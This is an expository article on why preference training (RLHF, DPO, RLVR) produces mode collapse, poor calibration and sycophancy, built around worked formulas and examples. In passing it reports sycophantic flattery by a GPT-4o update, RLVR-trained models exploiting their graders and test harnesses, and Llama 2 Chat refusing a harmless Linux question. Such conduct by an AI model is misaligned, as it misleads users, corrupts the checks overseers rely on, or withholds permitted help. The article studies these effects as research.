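# Side effects of preference training: which come from maximizing reward and which from flawed feedback

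## How preference training works, and two explanations for its side effects

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text and writes by repeatedly drawing from them. Chat assistants get much of their manner from preference training, a late stage of training in which the model learns from judgments of which of two or more answers is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Preference training made language models much more useful, but it also has unintended side effects. The models' answers become less varied, their confidence becomes a worse guide to whether they are right, and they agree too readily with users.

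Each of these is an artifact, meaning an unintended regularity in a model's behavior that training produced. There are two broad explanations. Preference training pushes a model to maximize a score, and maximizing may do damage however good the score is. Or the problem may be the score itself, because the people who supplied the judgments favor, say, responses that agree with them. Anyone who wants to remove an artifact needs to know which explanation applies, because paying for better raters makes sense if the score is flawed but will change very little if maximizing is the cause.

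### From raw text to a trained assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. The pretrained model knows a lot, but it imitates indiscriminately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why imitation falls short. If half of all people believe some misconception, the model should be aware of it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

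Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model learns to predict example answers word by word, as in pretraining and still with no reward, but the examples now show an assistant answering well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was trained. The team used a screening test to hire 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 prompts (the inputs a user types) for supervised fine-tuning.

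Next, the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts, and the contractors ranked these answers instead of writing their own. Ranking is faster than writing, and people can recognize a good answer that they could not have written. The result also depends on who does the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

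No team of contractors can grade every answer that a model produces in training, so the developers fit a stand-in. This is the reward model: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects such numbers to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, r is the reward, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. This probability depends only on d, the difference between the two rewards. With a difference of 0, the rater picks each answer half the time. The rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Fitting the reward model means estimating these differences from raters' choices. If raters choose one answer over another in 60% of comparisons,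 the reward model learns a difference of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

(Real raters split often. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a broad survey of what can go wrong with the method, collects agreement rates between 63% and 77%. The formula reads every split as a strength of preference. Two camps with firmly opposed tastes and one crowd that barely cares can produce the same number.)

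In the last stage the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

which is the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model. The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it stood before reward training, usually fresh from supervised fine-tuning; π is the model in training. The KL term (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced the measure) takes the answers that π now gives and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under π_ref. If the two models behave alike, the charge is zero. An answer that has become ten times as likely adds about 2.3 to the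 sum each time the model gives it, and the coefficient β sets the price per unit. A smaller β makes departures cheaper, so it means stronger optimization.

Without the penalty, models often drift into nonsense text that scores well. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the model's output.

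### The optimum, and other ways of reaching it

This maximization problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the ideal trained model gives answer y to prompt x. The right side divides the reward by β, takes the exponential, and multiplies the result by the reference model's probability of giving that answer. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because there are too many possible answers, but it cancels out when comparing two answers to the same prompt. This optimum is the goal of training, though real training only approximates it, and most of the theory of these artifacts starts from it.

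For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A in 60% of comparisons. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, becoming about 58 to 1, and the trained model gives A 98% of the time. The raters' feedback made A the more common answer, but the objective turned their mild preference into a near-uniform response.

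The reference probability is a factor in the formula, so if the reference model would never give some answer, the optimal model never gives it either, whatever its reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective and solves it for the reward, which gives β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the reward is put into the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves a classification problem, in which training adjusts the model until its probabilities, relative to the reference model's, predict which answer the raters chose. DPO thus drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning but in theory keeps the objective, so switching from RLHF to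 DPO should not remove a side effect that the objective causes.

Best-of-N selection leaves the model's weights alone. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the winner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat it as another way of tilting the reference model toward high reward, with N in the role of optimization strength. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so in their formulas a large β means strong optimization.)

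*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, which gives the model a binary reward depending on whether its answer passes a check. Typical tasks are school mathematics problems, where the check compares the final answer with the known one, and instructions that a program can test, such as a length limit. RLVR is relevant to the two explanations because it maximizes a reward without feedback from raters.

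Current recipes apply these methods in sequence. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, goes through several rounds of pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). The preferences used in such a pipeline can come from sources other than human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage used 125,000 pairs from a preset heuristic, another 125,000 in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse responses, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

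### Three artifacts

Mode collapse happens when a model keeps giving the same few answers although many others would be equally good. For example, a parent who asks an assistant for a new bedtime story each night might get one about a brave little fox on five nights out of seven. Repetition is a problem only when variety is useful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. It should say "probably" every time, not "yes" nine times and "no" the tenth.

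Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure which museums open on Mondays. If about nine in ten of the answers it gives with that much confidence are right, it is well calibrated; if only six in ten are, it is overconfident. Researchers measure confidence either by asking the model to state it or by computing it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, and the two measures can differ. OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had harmed GPT-4's calibration on question answering.

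Sycophancy is endorsing a user's view or work when truth or sound judgment does not support it. For example, a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but I'm not sure," and the assistant agrees, although it answers Canberra when the question comes without the hint. The error must depend on the hint. Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that come from ignorance, which the model would make even if the user expressed no view. Some researchers extend the term to excessive praise and emotional validation, which were the problem in the most notorious case. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and in one exchange the updated model told a user who felt like a god and a prophet, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*.

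### The flawless-feedback test

We can separate the two explanations by imagining training with flawless feedback and the same objective, reward minus β times the KL penalty. Raters would always recognize the better answer and prefer it by the right margin, and the reward model would reproduce their judgments without error on anything the model could write. Any side effects that remained after training to the optimum would come from maximizing the objective itself.

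An artifact is objective-caused if it would appear even with flawless feedback. It is feedback-caused if, under the same objective, it would not grow with flawless feedback. The test is growth because a model may already show the artifact before reward training begins, and flawless feedback would not necessarily remove it.

Mode collapse seems clearly to come from the objective. Even flawless raters would score one good bedtime story slightly above another, and with a small β, the optimal model would tell the higher-scoring story almost every time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that under common settings the optimum itself is narrow, whatever algorithm is used to reach it. Sycophancy seems to come from flawed feedback instead. A flawless rater scores a correction above a false agreement, so maximizing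 that score should push the model toward correcting people. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization can amplify a tilt toward agreement but cannot create one, so the tilt must come from the learned reward. The cause of changes in calibration is less obvious.

The test needs two stipulations. First, "feedback" means both the raters' judgments and the reward model fitted to them. Even when every label is right, the reward model can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers, and such errors count as flawed feedback. Second, flawless feedback judges one answer at a time, so it can't measure variety across many answers. A rater who looks at two bedtime stories can't tell that the model told the same one yesterday. It seems more natural to attribute this gap to the objective, which adds up the scores of single answers and has no term for the spread among them, than to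 the feedback. But this is a choice, and a reader who draws the line elsewhere will reclassify some side effects.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, makes an earlier, similar division. It sorts the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the "policy", the model being trained. The policy group includes failures that can occur even when the fitted reward accurately reflects human evaluations, which is close to the test above. Mode collapse is in this group. Sycophancy appears in three places: under raters with bad opinions, under raters whom a model can mislead, and, in the policy group, as an example of how trained systems come to seek influence over people. Its origin was unsettled enough in 2023 that the survey listed it under both explanations.

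RLVR is the closest real version of the thought experiment, since flattery can't sway a program that checks a sum. If answers also lose variety under RLVR, the raters are probably not the cause. But even this feedback has flaws. It covers only what a program can test, and Lambert notes that models trained this way at scale have learned to exploit their graders and test harnesses.

### What each classification predicts

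If a side effect is caused by maximizing reward, changing what training maximizes should reduce it even with the same raters, while better raters alone should not remove it. Researchers have proposed such changes for mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward of each outcome by the probability the model already gives it, so an answer the model already favors receives less reward each time it comes up. The paper also disputes the usual view that the KL penalty preserves variety, arguing that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only counteracts it.

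If flawed feedback causes an artifact, by contrast, better data should stop it from growing even if the objective stays the same, and restoring the old data should bring it back. Stronger optimization should push the artifact further in whichever direction the data favor. If the reward favors agreement on some prompts and correction on others, stronger optimization should make the model more sycophantic on the first set and less so on the second. An artifact of maximization itself would not be expected to reverse this way. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimization, the sign of the reward gap determines whether sycophancy increases or decreases. The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers to the same prompt.

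Reducing a side effect by changing the objective does not by itself show that the objective caused it. Raising β weakens the optimization and keeps the model closer to its reference, which shrinks artifacts of either kind. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief will also reduce sycophancy, even if the raters were entirely at fault. Changing the data can be misleading too. A dataset full of examples of the assistant contradicting people would reduce agreement whatever its cause, because it biases the feedback the opposite way instead of making it accurate. A cleaner experiment keeps the objective fixed, switches to data that more reliably rate good answers above bad ones, and then switches back to the old data.

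Knowing whether the objective or the feedback caused an artifact does not tell us how hard it is to remove. People wrote the objective and can write another. GX-Chen and colleagues follow their proof with a modest repair: they raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and report more variety with no loss of quality. Cleaning up the data can sometimes fix an artifact caused by feedback. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, saying it could not assist in harming any living being. Lambert attributes such refusals to an overcautious period in development, not to the algorithm, and says the problem faded very fast. But if raters cannot tell that a pleasant answer is false, better data may not be available. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the preference data, but say that removing human bias at the source is often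 infeasible and propose correcting the reward instead.

*Open Problems* likewise classifies problems on both sides of the division as "fundamental" or "tractable". A problem is fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, and tractable otherwise. The paper lists mode collapse, a policy problem, as tractable because other kinds of reinforcement learning can aim at a spread of answers, and lists the feedback problem that humans can be misled as fundamental.

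Some of the side effects people blame on preference training may come from earlier stages. Pretraining text is full of people agreeing with each other, and models that have had only pretraining already show sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow the range of a model's answers if a few dozen contractors with similar habits write the examples. These tendencies can persist because the reference model's probability for an answer is a factor in the formula for the optimum. If two answers earn the same reward, preference training leaves their relative odds unchanged. Finding out which stage caused a side effect therefore requires measuring the model after each stage, not just at the end.

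*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The model already showed some sycophantic agreement after supervised fine-tuning. The rate more than doubled with DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the heuristic pairs alone, which points to the feedback. But according to the title, the agreement came through neutral data, so someone checking the pairs for flattery might have found nothing to remove.

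## Theory: what maximizing reward does to the variety of answers

The argument that the objective causes mode collapse rests mostly on algebra that can be checked by hand. It is strongest when good answers differ slightly in reward and β is small. When several answers earn exactly the same reward, the algebra predicts less collapse than experiments find, so how training proceeds and what the model can represent must explain the rest.

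### Maximizing reward with no penalty

Without the KL penalty, the training objective is just the average reward, with each answer's reward weighted by how often the model gives that answer. This average can't exceed the highest reward, and it reaches that value only if the model always gives an answer that earns it. So if a single answer scores highest, the best possible model gives it every time.

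Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from problems of bad feedback. They argue that even if the learner explores perfectly and the reward captures human preferences perfectly, the optimal model still gives the same answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider the case where raters disagree. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer, 49% prefer the other, and the reward model records this split exactly. The majority's answer gets a slightly higher reward, so the optimal model gives it 100% of the time.

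If several answers tie for the highest reward, a model can maximize reward whether it gives all of them, in any mixture, or only one. Training may still lose the variety. The blog version of the Korbak paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences qualify, and repeating the word adds nothing to the reward, but the model still ended up with very little variety and mentioned Paris as often as it could.

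One commenter on the post argued that a model should often converge on the output that looks best, since the optimal action is not random. On this view, someone who wants ten different samples should use a reward that falls as an answer comes to resemble earlier ones, so that maximizing it produces variety. Convergence is right for factual questions, but a reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot penalize similarity to earlier answers. Korbak and colleagues also give practical reasons to keep a spread of answers even when the user wants only one. The spread carries information about the model's uncertainty, and methods that draw many answers and combine them often beat the single most likely answer.

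### What the KL penalty does to the odds

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalized objective as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, the exponential of r/β is the evidence, and the optimum π\* is the posterior. They conclude that the penalty avoids distribution collapse and preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same optimum and reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

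Both analyses rely on an identity that holds for any model π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Maximizing the penalized reward therefore means bringing the model as close as possible to π\*. If π\* is narrow, a better training algorithm will only make the model more reliably narrow.

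To see how narrow π\* is, GX-Chen and colleagues divide its probability for one answer by its probability for another. The factor Z cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

After training, the odds between two answers equal their odds in the reference model multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the odds become e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is an 88/12 split. With β = 0.01, they become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model gives the higher-reward answer more than 99.9% of the time. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1.

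In the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 means that raters choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.01, this small preference leads the model to give the less favored answer only about once in 22,000 tries.

Two answers make a misleading example, though, because a request for a story has an enormous number of possible answers. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give any of 1,001 answers, of which one scores 1.0 and the other thousand score 0.9. The formula then gives the best answer these shares:

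| β | Best of 2 answers | Best of 1,001 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 96% |

At β = 0.05, the best answer is about seven times as likely as any other single answer, but there are a thousand others, so the model keeps nearly all of its variety. At β = 0.01, that variety is almost gone. The same β can therefore greatly reduce variety when a question has only a handful of good answers, yet barely affect it when a request is open-ended.

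β also means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Learned reward models often give scores far outside the range from 0 to 1. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a chat model's average score from 10.9 to 15.6. If two good answers differ by a full point on a scale like that, even β = 0.1 produces odds of 22,000 to 1.

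When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one is more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a case in which the reference model gives an answer with reward 0.75 about 1.7% of the time and an answer with reward 1.0 about 0.26% of the time, so the lower-reward answer starts out nearly seven times as likely. By the formula, the two should become equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation the higher-reward answer overtook the other as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward answer would be about ten billion times as likely. A developer could tune β to balance this pair, but the same value would generally leave other pairs unbalanced.

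Some researchers have blamed the direction of the penalty. KL divergence isn't symmetric: the usual "reverse" version averages over the trained model's answers, while the "forward" version averages over the reference model's answers and so charges heavily for dropping any of them. The textbook view is that reverse KL picks out one peak of a distribution and forward KL covers them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds when someone fits an overly simple shape, such as one bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. For a flexible model they argue that the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards matter more than the direction. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

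$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number just above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This form assumes that the reference model can already produce an answer with the highest reward.) As β shrinks, Λ closes in on the highest reward and the best answer takes over.

Both penalties lead to a concentrated optimum as β shrinks, but the higher-reward answer takes over much more slowly with the forward penalty. In the two-answer example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a forward penalty with β = 0.01 gives a split of about 95/5, while the reverse penalty gives 99.995/0.005. At β = 0.001, the forward split is still about 99.5/0.5.

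### Nonzero probability is not variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training models that grade individual steps of reasoning, proves a lemma that under a KL penalty the optimum gives every action a probability above zero if the reference model does. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to rule out the effects described above.

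The lemma is correct, and it follows from the same formula for π\* that GX-Chen and colleagues use. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so an answer that starts with a positive probability keeps one. But that probability can be extremely small. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, setting β = 0.001 gives the slightly worse answer a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it would almost certainly never be sampled in practice.

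The disagreement is therefore about the definition of collapse. If collapse means that some answers become impossible, the penalty prevents it at any β above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting an optimum as varied only if all the high-reward answers have high probability. This is closer to what a user would notice. Korbak and colleagues' conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because the penalty keeps the optimum from being strictly a single answer and preserves useful variety when β is large compared with the differences in reward among good answers.

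### What the model inherits from its reference

When two correct answers earn equal reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model favors one over the other by 90/10, the optimum does too, at every β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one. The same is true of the forward penalty.

Xiao and colleagues criticize RLHF because the trained model keeps some of the reference model's preferences among answers. They hold that a model should match its raters, so if 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, it should give the answers in those proportions. They show that, with two possible answers, the optimal share for each is the reference model's share times the share that the reward alone would give, rescaled so the two add up to 1. When β = 1, the reward alone would give the raters'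 own split, so the trained model matches the raters only if the reference model gave both answers equally often.

The mismatch can be large. Suppose the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, while 70% of raters prefer B. Multiplying each answer's reference share by the share of raters who prefer it gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B, so the trained model gives A 79% of the time, although most raters preferred B. In the limit where the reference share approaches 0 or 100%, the raters' preferences no longer affect the result, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They show that it occurs even with an oracle reward, which represents human preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL penalty with any other f-divergence does not remove it.

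They also checked how unevenly real reference models split probability between responses. For each prompt, they drew two responses from Meta's Llama-2-7B and computed each response's share of their combined probability. The shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more evenly spread. A smaller model, OPT-1.3B, showed the same pattern. They suspect length is the cause. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if each additional word halves it, a text that is ten words longer is about a thousand times less likely.

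That explanation makes extreme odds between two particular texts poor evidence that a model disregards a minority view. The measurement compares two exact texts, but an opinion can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the probability that a model expresses it is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Any one wording of a long answer may be extremely unlikely even if the model often expresses the same content. Where the reference model does strongly favor some content over other content, the imbalance comes from an earlier stage of training.

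This also limits what we can conclude from the theory about RLVR, where all correct answers usually earn the same reward. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues include equal verifiable rewards among the settings whose optimum tends to concentrate on one region. With equal rewards, that happens only if the reference model already concentrated there.

### Collapse among equally correct answers

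*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that produces all the correct answers. Any penalty, however small, breaks this tie. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The correct answers keep their original proportions, so in theory RLVR should lose no variety among them.

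In practice, maximizing reward often makes a model's answers less varied. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR made a model more likely to solve a problem on one try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries, sometimes less likely than before RLVR.

His main explanation is that training may be unable to produce the filtered model. For a model that writes word by word, reproducing the right mixture of correct answers takes coordinated changes wherever those answers branch, whereas memorizing one of them is easy. If a model can't combine full variety with perfect accuracy, β determines how much of one training gives up for the other.

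Maximizing reward can remove a lot of variety for a small gain. Suppose a varied model is right 99% of the time and gives many correct answers equally often, while a repetitive model always gives the same correct answer. The repetitive model earns 0.01 more in average reward, and its extra KL penalty is roughly β times the natural logarithm of the number of correct answers. At β = 0.001, the repetitive model scores higher overall unless the varied model has more than about 22,000 equally likely correct answers.

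Dymetman demonstrates the effect on a model small enough to compute exactly. The model generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The model being trained generates each symbol based only on the one before it. The last symbol therefore can't depend directly on the first, so the model cannot represent the filtered model.

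With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences a model can get right by copying the previous symbol: 63% on 000, 20% on 111 and 14% on 222. With β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%, and with β = 0.01 it had 99.6%. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, which is like going from 22 equally likely sequences to one. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0, equivalent to seven or eight sequences. Dymetman found a model of the same limited type that covers the filtered model's sequences much better, but only 39% of its output was valid, so part of the variety was lost in making the output valid.

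The last stage of this collapse, in which only 000 remains, has a different cause. A model that copies its previous symbol can start with 0, 1 or 2, so it can produce three valid sequences: 000, 111 and 222. A mixture of the three is exactly as accurate as 000 alone and, with suitable proportions, closer to the base model, so it scores higher on the penalized objective. Since training still ended at 000, it must have got stuck before reaching a better solution.

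Dymetman reports a clearer case of the same problem. Even when he gave the model enough memory to represent the filtered model, training with a small β caused collapse, because the steep early gains from producing valid answers pushed the model toward a single answer before it could approach the right mixture. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. A perfect checker would not have prevented any of these collapses. Fixing a narrow optimum requires a different objective, but a run that gets stuck may need only a gentler schedule.

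*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, describes one way in which training can drift like this. The setting is idealized. A model chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with no penalty, and its parameters move continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. The theorem gives the rate at which the odds between outcomes i and j change:

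$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Probability multiplies the advantage because the model learns from the answers it gives, so common answers get more of the update. (The paper's abstract describes the change as linear in the reward difference, which is looser than the theorem.)

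For example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% and wrong answer C 10%. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9, and A and B each have an advantage of 0.1. The logarithm of the odds of A over B then grows at a rate of 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, although the two answers are equally good. Solving the equations for this case shows that the odds rise from 2 to 1 at the start to 4 to 1 when the error rate has fallen to 1%, and to 10 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.1%. They keep growing after that, more and more slowly, without limit.

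Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. In the example, however, collapse occurs only if the model also has worse answers to learn from. If everything the model can produce earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, in this idealized setting, the probabilities don't change. The theorem also doesn't apply when training includes a KL penalty, because the objective is then no longer average reward alone. At the penalized optimum, the odds of A to B return to 2 to 1. But if β is small, the pull toward those odds is weak, and training may end before it has much effect.

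The paper illustrates the feedback loop in a small grid where an agent can reach one goal by 35 paths and another by 7. Both goals earn the same reward, and the agent found both early in training. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with others in its group, nearly all attempts ended at the goal with 35 paths, despite a bonus for randomness. Something similar could happen in language, where an answer that can be phrased in many ways starts with an advantage over one that can be phrased in only a few.

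GX-Chen and colleagues found the same kind of excess in a real language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was in the required format. Under the ratio formula, ones and twos should keep their original proportions at any value of β. But in all but one of the ordinary training runs, across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers.

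Most of those runs settled on 1, which the model had favored from the start, but apparently not all did. Equal rewards can't reverse the order of two answers in the optimum, so a run that settles on 2 has reached a result the formula rules out. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, combined with luck in the early samples, would explain both the size of the effect and the occasional run that settles on 2. The experiment is good evidence that reward maximization destroys variety even when no raters are involved, but weaker evidence that the shape of the optimum is the cause.

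### How far the optimum predicts a trained model

Another of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments errs in the opposite direction, with less collapse than a narrow optimum would suggest. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real users' prompts against a learned reward model, then drew ten answers to each of a set of test prompts. The average number of distinct answers was 4.0 before training and 3.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning, well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell slightly, from 0.220 to 0.192, and a measure of variety in wording rose. This was the same run in which the average reward climbed from 10.9 to 15.6. The model clearly learned to score higher, but it stopped far short of one answer per prompt. (It was already a chat model, so earlier training may have used up some of its variety.)

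The formula for the optimum therefore predicts the direction of change better than the amount. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, even the optimum shifts the odds by a factor of only 2.7. Severe collapse at a moderate β requires larger reward gaps between good answers, a training process that overshoots the optimum, or repeated training. If developers train twice against the same reward and use the first result as the reference model for the second round, the exponential factor applies twice, so two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05.

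The feedback could also reduce variety. If raters slightly prefer familiar-sounding text, a tendency known as typicality bias, then among equally good answers, those the reference model already gives most often receive higher reward.

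## Theory: why maximizing reward spoils calibration

Maximizing reward concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. This reduces variety and can also harm calibration, because the probabilities from which the model draws its answers serve as a measure of its confidence. If training raises one answer's probability from 60% to nearly 100%, the model looks certain, but the answer is no more likely to be right than before. This is the main argument that maximizing reward harms calibration even when the feedback is flawless. It applies to the probabilities a model computes, and much less to the confidence it states in words.

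### Three ways to measure confidence

For a multiple-choice question, the simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives each option's letter as its next word. For questions without fixed options, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how many answers agree. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, in whatever wording, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is and use the number it writes.

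In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse. People who chat with an assistant see only its text, so they have to rely on the confidence it states. Automated systems can also use the word probabilities, for example to decide when to look something up.

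Most studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average these gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if reporting the true chances gives the best average score, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse.

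Suppose a question has options A, B and C, and given everything the model has learned, they are right with chances of 60, 30 and 10%. In other words, among many questions that the model can't tell apart, A is right in 60%, B in 30% and C in 10%. Log loss, the quantity that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the model gives the options probabilities q, its average log loss is

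$$-0.6 \ln q_A - 0.3 \ln q_B - 0.1 \ln q_C$$

Expected log loss is smallest when the model's probabilities exactly match the true chances of 60/30/10. Any other probabilities add a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the true chances and the model's probabilities, so log loss is strictly proper.

Suppose training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.6q_A + 0.3q_B + 0.1q_C, and moving probability from B or C to A always raises it.

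| How often the model answers A / B / C | Average log loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 1.21 | 0.57 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.60 |

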